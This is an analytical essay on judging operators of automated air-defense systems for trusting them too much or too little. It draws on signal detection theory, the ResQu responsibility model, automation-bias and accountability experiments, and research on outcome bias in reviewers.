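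Luck can also hide a bad decision. According to The Maritime Executive's *USS Gettysburg Shoots Down F/A-18 Fighter in Friendly Fire Incident*, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea in February 2024 after the crew failed to identify it. Both missiles missed because of a technical error. A German spokesman said it had become clear only in hindsight that the drone was not hostile. If the missiles had worked, the Hessen would have destroyed a friendly aircraft ten months before the Gettysburg did.

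This selection problem makes it risky to use inquiries to decide how much crews should trust their systems. It affects the strong claim less, because that claim concerns only what happens after a failure. But a failure that looks like somebody's fault attracts reporters and congressional hearings, while one that everybody accepts as bad luck may get a short, unpublished internal review. Operators may therefore escape blame more often than the famous cases suggest.

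## Decision theory: the trade-off between errors and the operator's share in the outcome

Some crews will shoot down a friendly jet, or let a missile through, even if everyone makes the best decision the evidence allows. Signal detection theory, which grew out of radar work in the 1940s and 1950s, explains why. It covers any repeated yes-or-no judgment based on ambiguous evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) lists more than a dozen such judgments, including "Is that plane intending to attack this ship?"

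### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose a defense gives every track a score for how much it resembles an attacker, based on its speed, height, course and signals. Attackers tend to score high and harmless aircraft low, but the two ranges overlap because an airliner can leave late and ignore the radio, and an attacker can fly slowly along an air corridor.

Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the scores separate the two groups. It is the distance between the groups' average scores, in standard deviations. At a d′ of zero, the scores are useless for telling the groups apart. The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alarm or a crew fires. A better radar improves sensitivity, whereas moving the threshold requires no new information about the track.

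A lower threshold catches more attackers but also more harmless aircraft. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5 percent might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At 2 percent, the same radiologist reading the same X-rays might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. A navy that tells its captains to be less patient but gives them no better information should expect the same trade-off.

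### When to fire

Let p be the probability that a track is hostile, F the cost of a wrongful engagement and M the cost of a missed one. Firing costs F if the track is harmless, so its average cost is (1 − p) × F. Holding costs M if the track is hostile, so its average cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × F,

which rearranges to

**p > F / (F + M).**

If firing on a non-hostile track and failing to fire on a hostile one are equally bad, a crew should fire when the track is more likely hostile than not. If failing to fire is ten times as bad, the crew should fire when the probability that the track is hostile is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

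*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) gives formulas for accepting or rejecting an alarm that lead to the same rule. The formulas also include the benefits of correct decisions, so F becomes the difference in value between rightly holding fire and wrongly firing, and M becomes the difference between rightly firing and wrongly holding fire.

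### An example with invented numbers

In this example, a system flags 95 percent of attackers and 5 percent of harmless tracks. The crew has no other evidence, and M is ten times F. The table shows the results for 100,000 tracks in a quiet sea and in a dangerous one.

| | Quiet sea: 2 attackers per 1,000 tracks | Dangerous sea: 20 attackers per 1,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 2,000 |
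| Attackers flagged | 190 | 1,900 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 4,990 | 4,900 |
| Chance that a flagged track is hostile | About 4% | About 28% |
| Total cost of firing at every flagged track | 5,090 F | 5,900 F |
| Total cost of never firing | 2,000 F | 20,000 F |
| Better policy | Hold | Fire |

In the quiet sea, 4 percent is below the 9 percent threshold, so the crews are right to hold fire, and all 200 attackers get through, including the 190 that the system flagged. Investigators of almost any of these attacks would find that the crew had disregarded an alarm, which would look like under-trust.

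In the dangerous sea, the crews are right to fire even though 72 percent of their targets are harmless. If a crew there shot down a harmless aircraft, investigators would find that it had acted on an alarm that was usually wrong, and this would look like over-trust. Yet both crews gave the alarm exactly the weight it deserved.

The best policy switches at about 5 attackers per 1,000 tracks. Two crews with the same equipment and values should therefore follow opposite policies if one faces a higher rate than that and the other a lower one.

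This doesn't prove that operators are in a double bind. Investigators could consider how common attackers were and how reliable the alarm was, and clear both crews. But they would need figures from all the encounters that went well, which they couldn't get from a single failure even if they were free of outcome bias.

The operator also has to work with an alarm threshold that somebody else chose. If the scores of attackers and harmless tracks follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold for the quiet sea is much stricter than the one in the example. It would flag about 68 percent of attackers and only 0.2 percent of harmless tracks. Firing at every flagged track would then produce a total loss of about 880 F, less than half the loss from never firing. Crews would still shoot down about 230 harmless aircraft and miss about 65 attackers, but they could not do this well with an alarm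 set too low, however carefully they thought about it.

Low thresholds are common in practice. Swets and colleagues write that buyers of cockpit warning systems often specify a high detection rate without mentioning false alarms, and that manufacturers comply. Officials wondered whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in 20 was real. In the quiet sea, one in 27 is real. The Federal Aviation Administration also considered a luggage scanner for plastic explosives with the same 95 and 5 percent rates as the invented system. Because real bombs are so rare, the scanner would have produced an estimated 5 million false alarms for each true one.

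### Ways out of the trade-off

Better evidence reduces both errors at once. A second source helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. In signal detection theory, two independent sources with d′ values of 2.0 and 1.5 can give a combined d′ of up to 2.5, the square root of the sum of their squares. A crew that sees only an alarm light achieves a lower combined d′, because the light doesn't show whether the score was just over the threshold or far above it.

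A radio warning can provide a second source of evidence. Suppose that 80 percent of harmless aircraft answer or turn away and that no attacker does. In the quiet sea, the warning then rules out about 4,000 of the 4,990 harmless flagged aircraft. The chance that a remaining track is an attacker rises from 4 to 16 percent, so the crew should now fire. In the dangerous sea it rises to 66 percent, so most of the remaining tracks are now hostile.

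These figures depend on the pilots hearing the call and knowing it is for them. Neither was likely for most of the Vincennes's warnings, so the airliner's silence was weak evidence. Repeating the call on the same frequency added little, since a pilot who isn't listening to that frequency will miss every call.

The firing rule describes one choice at one moment, but a crew that holds fire can usually still shoot half a minute later. Waiting is worthwhile until the last moment at which the weapon would still work, but only if useful evidence arrives in the meantime. Captain Rogers of the Vincennes sensibly waited, but the last reports to reach him were wrong. A Phalanx crew with six seconds will get no useful evidence by waiting.

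Swets and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker with several graded actions available can set two or three thresholds on the same probability. Suppose a needless radio call does a thousandth of the harm of a wrongful engagement, and a call prevents one attack in ten. If M is still ten times F, the call is worth making whenever the chance of an attacker exceeds about 0.1 percent. In the quiet sea, the chance that an average track is an attacker exceeds that threshold before the system has flagged anything. The Coontz's crew took intermediate steps when it challenged an Iraqi jet and prepared its weapons without firing.

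The trade-off excuses fewer people than it first seems to. It can explain why a careful crew wrongly fired or held fire, but not why a crew failed to call, turn the ship or check a second source when there was time.

### Disputed costs and unknown odds

The firing rule needs values for F and M, and people disagree about both. If only deaths count, M is 37 for an attack like the one on the Stark. If the harmless aircraft is an airliner with 290 people aboard, the threshold is 290/327, or 89 percent. If it is a Tornado with a crew of two, the threshold is 2/39, or 5 percent. A captain who can't tell an airliner from a fighter therefore doesn't know F, and a shot that would be reasonable against a fighter would be reckless against an airliner.

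Counting lives equally is a choice. After the attack on the Stark, revised rules of engagement stressed captains' duty to protect their own crews but did not specify how much extra weight to give them. Diplomatic damage also counts, as does the harm to a force when its pilots fear their own side's missiles.

When nobody sets a common threshold, people choose their own. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians to look for cracks, using two imaging methods. According to Swets and colleagues, some technicians reported cracks in almost none of the sound specimens, while others reported them in nearly all. The technicians also differed in skill, but the spread of false alarms showed that they did not agree on how much evidence they needed to report a crack. An operator without guidance on F and M is in a similar position, and investigators can later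 judge the operator by a threshold that nobody had set beforehand.

The base rate, or the share of tracks that are attackers, is just as hard to estimate. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), who apply signal detection theory to the role of values in science, conclude that nobody can set a threshold properly without base-rate information. Experience may provide little of it. The roughly 330 harmless Iraqi flights in the nine months before the attack on the Stark are consistent with any rate up to about 10 per 1,000. In the invented example the best policy changes at 5 per 1,000, so the crew could not have worked out from those flights which policy was right.

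A base rate can also change overnight when a war begins or a neighbor changes sides. The 95 and 5 percent figures are averages, usually from tests, and may be wrong for a damaged radar or crowded airspace. The rule is still useful for judging operators because it shows what a critic has to establish. Someone who accuses a crew of over-trust is claiming that p was below the threshold, and should be able to give rough values for both p and the threshold.

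### Measuring the operator's share

When a machine supplies most of the evidence, it is also unclear how much of the decision was the operator's own. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, proposed a way to measure this in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). They define causal responsibility as the human's unique share in determining what the combined system does. Their main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator.

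The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a choice whose options have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy H is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over the options. A choice that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that always goes the same way has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the system's label and X the operator's choice to fire or hold. Then

**Responsibility = H(X | Y) / H(X).**

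The numerator is the uncertainty about the operator's choice that remains once the label is known, and the denominator is the uncertainty before it is known. The ratio ranges from 0, when the label fully determines the choice, to 1, when the label makes no difference to it.

Suppose the system labels half of all tracks hostile and the operator follows each label 90 percent of the time. The operator then fires at half the tracks, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the label is known, the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 × log₂(0.9) − 0.1 × log₂(0.1), or 0.47 bits. The operator's share is therefore 47 percent, which may seem high for someone who overrules the system one time in ten. At 99 percent agreement the share falls to 8 percent, and at 100 percent it is zero.

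According to Douer and Meyer, how much a perfectly rational operator should rely on the system depends mainly on the ratio of the system's sensitivity (d′) to the operator's. In their example, one track in five is a target, and the operator and the designers agree about costs. The operator's share in the outcome falls below 20 percent when the system's d′ is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. An operator who rightly follows a far better system every time therefore has no causal responsibility for the result, despite having the authority to overrule the system.

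The operator's share in the outcome rises again if the operator and the designers have different priorities. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, a more than tenfold difference between their thresholds raises the share from under 10 percent to 40 or 50 percent. If a good system's threshold reflects the wrong priorities, a sensible operator often has to ignore its advice.

Douer and Meyer also find that the operator's share in the outcome can be the same whether a weapon fires unless a person stops it or fires only if a person approves. This is because their model leaves out time, and therefore operators who are distracted or too slow to act. They acknowledge this limit, and also that the model assumes stable conditions and an operator who knows how good the system is. These assumptions did not all hold for most of the crews in the famous cases.

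The model measures how independent the operator's choices are of the machine's output, not whether those choices are good. An operator who ignored the label and tossed a coin would score 100 percent. One who always did the opposite of what the label recommended would score zero, because the label would still predict every choice. The score is also undefined in the earlier example of the quiet sea, where crews never fire, because H(X) is zero and the formula divides zero by zero.

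### Testing the model on students

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer compared the model's predictions with what people did. Sixty students played quality inspectors, deciding from a rectangle's height whether a product was intact or defective. A red or green square showed an automated system's classification. The experimenters controlled how much the heights of intact and defective products overlapped, and so how well each student could judge alone. Each student worked with a weak system, which was right 69 percent of the time, and a strong one, which was right 87 percent. The penalty for missing a defect was twice the penalty for rejecting an intact product.

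A second experiment gave 30 students the harder version of the task and two strong systems. One system's threshold suited the students' costs. The other had a much lower threshold, so it caught almost every defect but also flagged 65 percent of the good products.

| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
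| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% |
| Weak (second experiment) | Strong, very low threshold | 73% | 85% |

The correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages overstates the model's accuracy. It is based on only six averages, and it shows that the model ranks the conditions well, not that its predicted values are right. When weak students used a strong, suitable system, their measured share in the outcome was more than three times the predicted share in both experiments.

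Those students trusted the system too little. In the first experiment they reached a combined d′ of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the colored square. Their larger share of the decision consisted partly of mistakes they had added. A large share is therefore a poor sign of meaningful human control, although the model's creators suggest using it as a measure of that control.

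### A control room in a dairy

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) studied a real workplace, an Israeli dairy with 30 large milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full container is empty, and if the operator then presses the button, the milk is ruined.

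Each container produces about 4.8 correct alerts a day and 0.0012 false ones, so an alert is right 99.975 percent of the time. Operators estimated that their own judgment of whether a container was empty was 90 percent accurate. Even when an operator believes that a container still has milk, an alert has a 99.8 percent chance of being right.

Flushing a full container costs 5,040 shekels on average. Climbing up to check one that turns out to be empty costs 750 shekels in lost production. By the same reasoning as the firing rule, checking pays only if the chance of a false alert exceeds 750/(750 + 5,040), or 13 percent. For the doubting operator, that chance is about 0.2 percent. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, which makes the operator's causal share zero.

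The researchers then described three incidents to five members of staff: a control-room operator, a shift supervisor, a production worker, the quality manager and the chief financial officer.

| Incident | Loss (shekels) | How the staff judged the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys a false alert on a busy morning; the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier | 10,000 | The control-room operator assigns little responsibility; the other four assign full or nearly full responsibility |
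| Obeys a false alert on a container filled some hours earlier | 2,000 | The supervisor and both managers assign partial responsibility; the production worker still assigns full responsibility |
| Doubts a true alert and goes to check | 750 | Most approve of the action, but the supervisor, the financial officer and the production worker still hold the operator responsible for the loss |

Three of the five staff therefore held the operator responsible both for trusting the alert and for doubting it. This resembles a small double bind, although most of the staff thought the operator who checked had acted properly. In their view, being responsible for a loss did not always mean having done something wrong. The ratings came from one person in each role, and Douer and colleagues rightly call them anecdotal.

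The researchers treat the high ratings as unfair to an operator whose true share was zero, but in the first incident the critics have a stronger case than that suggests. A container holds enough milk for about four hours, so one filled half an hour earlier was almost certainly not empty. The supervisor knew when it had been filled and said that the operator could have called to ask. The calculation compares obeying the alert with a 15-minute inspection and leaves out this much quicker option. Following the alert may be the best policy on average and still be a mistake when a phone call would have revealed that the container had recently been filled.

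### Judging one decision

A share averaged over many decisions is a poor guide to a single accident. Douer and Meyer later added measures for past events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. Another rates how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew, by comparing its expected value with that of the best available action.

In the worked example, a system reports a signal, and its evidence alone puts the chance that one is present at 72 percent. The operator's own observation alone would put it at 1 percent. Combining the two properly gives 8 percent. With the costs in the example, the operator should act only if the chance is above 40 percent, so overriding the system is reasonable, though it will be wrong 8 percent of the time. In those cases, the operator has a large causal share in the bad outcome without having made a bad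 decision, because the operator supplied 79 percent of the information by the measure used in the example.

This is much closer to what an inquiry needs, but the reasonableness score has a technical flaw. It depends on the exponential of the difference between expected values, so it changes with the units. In the example, following the system's advice scores almost zero. Dividing every cost and benefit by 100, as if converting cents to dollars, raises the score for the same choice to about 85 percent. The score reliably identifies the better action, but the score it gives the worse one is partly arbitrary.

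### Causal share and duty

A small causal share in the outcome does not by itself clear an operator of blame. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) separates traceability, a technical record of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for what they did or failed to do. A lifeguard on a calm beach rarely changes the outcome but still has a duty to watch the water. Likewise, an operator has a duty to supervise a reliable defense because it is wrong on rare occasions.

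ResQu also gives the same score, zero, to an operator who examines every recommendation and agrees with it, one who approves everything without looking, and one who had left the room while the gun was in automatic. Investigators would want to treat these operators very differently.

What the operator knew, or should have known, is missing as well. Beckers, in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, holds a person responsible only if their action caused the outcome and they were in some way aware of the action's possible moral consequences. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that methods based on causal contribution tend to blame the largest contributor disproportionately. They propose asking instead what would have happened if each party had known what it could be expected to know. That standard would separate the Gettysburg's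 visible equipment faults from its hidden software defects.

The model is more persuasive about organizations than about individuals. Douer and Meyer warn that a service can give someone the duty to control a weapon without the authority or the information to do so. *Meaningful human control* (2021) lists as one requirement for such systems that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control them. If an operator can do no better than agree with the machine every time, the decisions that affect the outcome are which threshold and mode to use and whether to deploy the system at all. Designers make some of these decisions and commanders make others, and a calculation that begins when the label appears on the screen leaves all of them out.

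## Experiments on operators: following, ignoring and overriding automation

When investigators fault an operator for trusting a machine too much or too little, they assume that a careful person in the same position would have trusted it about the right amount. Experiments can test this assumption in a way that inquiries cannot, because the experimenter decides when the machine will be wrong and counts every encounter, including the ones that go well.

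Researchers often count errors in a way that makes people look worse than they are. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how such studies measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. By that definition, a person who sensibly follows a system that is right 99 times in 100 is counted as over-relying on it once. Following wrong advice is evidence of over-trust only if the person had better information and enough time to use it.

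### An aid that was right 88 times in 100

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that meets both conditions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave them instructions.

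The flights contained 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent at six and gave a wrong instruction at six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never failed.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the six at which the aid stayed silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
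| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid also followed 3.9 of its six wrong instructions on average, though they could have caught each mistake by glancing at the right gauge. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

Over all 100 events, these students did better with the aid than without it, although anyone who looked only at its twelve failures would conclude that it had ruined their judgment. But they added almost nothing of their own, since a student who always obeyed the aid without looking at a gauge would have scored 88.

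The students underestimated the aid's reliability but still failed to check it. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events correctly, when the actual figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

A wrong button press doesn't show whether the student never looked at the gauge, looked but believed the aid instead, or looked without taking in the reading. Investigators have the same difficulty after a shootdown, where it matters more because not looking is much easier to call negligent than looking but not taking in the information.

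### A robot that guessed

People may follow bad advice far more often when they have nothing to check it against. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues gave 135 people a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, and then had to remember how one was marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could then change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

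Participants changed 58 percent of the answers that the robot disputed. Their first answers were right 72 percent of the time, but when the robot disagreed, their final answers were right only 54 percent of the time.

Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong tendency to overtrust, which seems a little harsh. The robot told participants it could make mistakes, but they did not know it was guessing, and they never learned which answers had been right. On average they were only 55 percent confident in their first answers. Someone that unsure has no strong reason to keep an answer when a partner who seems about equally good disagrees. Participants also kept some sense of when they had been right. If they had changed 58 percent of the disputed answers at random, their accuracy would have dropped to about 46 percent.

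The experiment shows that people can't recognize a useless adviser without feedback. Crews in combat get very little feedback, since they may not find out for hours what they shot at.

### Nine thousand civilians and 236 cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used a task closer to air defense. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

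People with a moderate background in AI, scored by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience, relied on the AI most. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. For experience alone, the estimates were 20 percent for people with the least, 25 percent for those in the middle and 18 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

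The curve is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. The fall from 25 to 16 percent therefore shows less reliance on the advice, but not necessarily better judgment. There is some evidence of better judgment among people who had done badly in the practice rounds. In that group, the rate of accurate use of the advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 with more background in AI.

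Participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Their experience was also with programming and everyday applications, whereas an operator's is with one particular radar and may include years of seeing where it goes wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. As a share of only the trials with wrong advice, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

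This is encouraging, but it's hard to say what caused it. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right against the civilians' 52 percent. They also took the test three years later. The adjustment accounts for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of military training from the effect of being the kind of person who goes to West Point.

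The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of trials. If so, the cadets avoided one error without making more of the other, which is what a service would want. But the figure is doubtful, because it is based on about as many trials as there were easier rounds in which the AI gave any advice. It therefore seems to include people who kept an answer the AI had just confirmed.

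Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that their adviser had been tested extensively as when they read that testing was still under way (8.5 versus 4.6 percent). The authors see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In the experiment, however, the well-tested advisers were right no more often than the others, so the cadets were responding sensibly to a description that did not predict accuracy. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position, since most of what they knew about their system's reliability came from the Army.

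### Crying wolf

False alarms make people less likely to respond to later alarms. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on another task while alarms went off, some true and some false. About nine in ten students answered a share of the alarms that roughly matched the share that were true, rather than answering all or none.

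This is a kind of calibration, because people respond more to a better alarm, but it is a bad policy. Suppose three alarms in four are real and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Someone who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who answers three in four, picked at random, is right 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5 percent of the time. If missing a real attack is worse than answering a false alarm, the random policy does worse still.

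A crew that behaved like these students would ignore some real warnings from a fairly good alarm, and investigators could reasonably call that under-trust. Ignoring some alarms makes sense only if the crew has another way to tell which ones to ignore. The operator on the Stark who silenced his missile alarm went further than the students, because he could no longer respond to any of its sounds.

### Helping people catch a machine's mistakes

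In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors it causes. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared beside every instruction.

Only the lesson about automation bias reduced errors. Students who received it followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 among those taught only that they could check. The lesson did not reduce errors of omission, and neither the prompt nor a second crew member reduced either kind of error.

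The result for pairs casts some doubt on the Navy's practice of having several sailors check one another, but it is not conclusive. The second student also had a pile of multiplication problems to do, and with 96 crews spread over twelve combinations of conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Still, an order to verify, the most obvious remedy after an accident, had no clear effect in this experiment.

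According to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), an explanation can make people rely on AI too much, but it reduces over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. People may also misjudge how explanations affect them. In a National Intelligence University study (2023), participants reported relying more on advice that came with a better explanation, but in fact they did not.

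The effort it takes to check or correct an automated system seems to matter a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewing an AI system's suggestions were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. The screens on the Vincennes made it laborious to check whether a plane was climbing, and a better display would probably have helped more than any reminder to check.

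*Trusting the Tool* also mentions that people rely less on bad advice if they decide for themselves before seeing it. Participants in both the drone experiment and the aircraft experiments decided before seeing the advice. A Patriot operator usually sees the machine's label first, so these experiments may underestimate how often real crews follow a wrong label.

Advice can also narrow the range of answers people consider. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people earn more for accuracy. In air defense, "I don't know" is often the most useful answer because it leads to a radio call or a second look, but most laboratory tasks allow only "friend" or "enemy".

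### Having to answer for it

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability. Students did the same kind of flight task with an aid that sometimes failed. Some expected to explain their overall performance afterwards, some to explain the accuracy of their decisions, and others to answer for a narrower part of the task. A comparison group did not expect to explain anything.

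Students held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors of both commission and omission. Students held accountable for something narrower did not get the same benefit, so what people expect to be accountable for matters at least as much as whether they expect to be accountable at all.

The fall in omissions is the more informative result. A student can avoid commission errors just by trusting the aid less and obeying it less often, which in signal detection theory only moves the threshold. But to catch an event that the aid has failed to announce, the student has to gather better evidence by checking the gauges more often. At least part of the improvement was therefore in judgment.

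Professionals responded differently. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits through simulated flights, and imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment had imposed it, double-checked more and made fewer errors. The researchers made that comparison only after the experiment, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable. An extra warning may also add little for professional pilots, who already expect to answer for a crash, and the same is surely true of warship captains.

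*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on a simulated combat identification task. Students who were not accountable for their decisions made more errors with an aid that was right 60 percent of the time than with one that was right 80 percent of the time. The less reliable aid did not increase errors among students who were accountable, perhaps because they relied more on their own eyes.

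In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins asked 40 people to manage resources with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy shared more but took longer. A Phalanx gun crew has about six seconds to approve a shot, which leaves no time for such a delay.

People also need to feel that the decision is theirs. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a delivery drone through ten emergencies. Software blocked the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants felt less responsible for a crash only when a single action remained. That was also the only condition in which the software's help clearly improved their decisions. A designer who wants the best results may therefore leave operators feeling the least responsible. A service that then threatens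 them with blame is doing so to people who don't feel in charge.

### Danger, boredom and rare events

No lives were at stake in these experiments. Stress might make people cling to a machine's answer or ignore it, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that it can either worsen or reduce automation bias. The students' error rates therefore can't simply be applied to a crew under fire, and it isn't clear whether the crew would make more errors or fewer.

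Another difference is that Skitka's aid failed twelve times in a little over an hour, which gave attentive students plenty of chances to learn that it was fallible, whereas a crew may watch an air-defense system for months without a real attack. People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens, so omissions may be more common at sea than in the laboratory.

Personal danger doesn't reliably solve this. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested the company's Autopilot himself. Few people were better placed to know the system's limits, and his own life was at risk. Yet he wrote afterwards that he had driven past his exits because he was immersed in emails and calls, though he admitted that this was not a recommended use.

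Laboratory accountability is also much milder than what officers can face. A student explains a few choices to a researcher an hour later, while an officer may face an inquiry whose members already know the outcome, and may lose their career as a result.

### Better judgment or a different threshold?

Blaming operators for misplaced trust is fair only if they could have done better. The flight experiments show that they sometimes could have, since students who could see accurate gauges made fewer mistakes when they expected to answer for their decisions. But the experiments also show that ordinary people make many such mistakes when given a mostly reliable aid, so an investigator who finds one learns very little about whether that operator was unusually careless.

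The threat of blame seems to improve judgment when it covers a person's overall performance and the person has both something to check and time to check it. An operator who fears blame but has no better source to consult can only become more or less willing to fire. These experiments did not penalize one kind of error more heavily than the other and then count both, so the evidence that blame changes the threshold for firing is indirect. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that people sometimes decide worse when they try to anticipate what the person judging them would prefer.

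A captain who has read about the Stark has a fairly clear idea of what whoever reviews the captain's decisions would prefer. If the threat of blame leads the captain to man the consoles and radio aircraft earlier, it has done some good. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and no good second source of information. Fear of a reprimand could have made the crew hold its fire, but it would have done the same if the target had been a real missile.

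## Experiments on observers: whom people blame

People who review an operator's decision almost always know its outcome, which the operator did not know when deciding. Psychologists have studied the effect of this knowledge since the 1970s, mostly with short written stories about doctors, gamblers and drivers. In newer stories, a machine gives advice or shares control. Unlike an inquiry, an experiment can hold constant everything the person in the story knew and change only the outcome, or only whether the person agreed with the machine.

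### Judging by the result

Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once it has happened. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff told people how a situation had ended and asked them to estimate the odds that people who did not know the ending would have given it. Their estimates were higher than the odds those people actually gave. Outcome bias means judging the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly, which can happen even when everyone agrees on the odds. In the firing rule, hindsight bias distorts an observer's estimate of p, the probability that a track is hostile, while outcome bias leads the observer to condemn a decision that was right for that p.

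Hindsight is especially hard to undo when the evidence is visual. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin's observation that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even lay jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A chart of Flight 655's steady climb probably affects readers in much the same way.

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) isolated outcome bias by telling participants the odds. In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one story, a 55-year-old man had heart pain. An operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The second and third experiments, with about 40 people each, used a scale from −30 to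 30.

| Decision | Scale | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery (first experiment) | −3 to 3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Physician chooses heart surgery (second experiment) | −30 to 30 | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| Physician orders a useless cancer test | −30 to 30 | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Physician skips the useless test | −30 to 30 | −1.0 | −9.3 |
| Man gives up a sure $200 for an 80 percent chance of $300 | −30 to 30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
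| Man takes the sure $200 | −30 to 30 | 15.1 (he would have lost the gamble) | 9.3 (he would have won it) |

The bias is consistent but fairly small. In the second experiment, people who were told the patient had died still rated the choice of surgery 15.7 out of 30. They approved of the physician somewhat less after a bad result, but most still thought the decision was sound.

The cancer test is a more worrying case for anyone who runs an inquiry. The patient had a 5 percent chance of cancer, and she and her physician had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance reached 20 percent. Even a positive test would have raised it to only about 17 percent, so the test could not change their decision, and it carried a cost and a risk. People still rated the physician who ordered it far above the one who skipped it, whatever the result. An officer who repeats a radio call on a frequency nobody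 is listening to may get the same undeserved credit.

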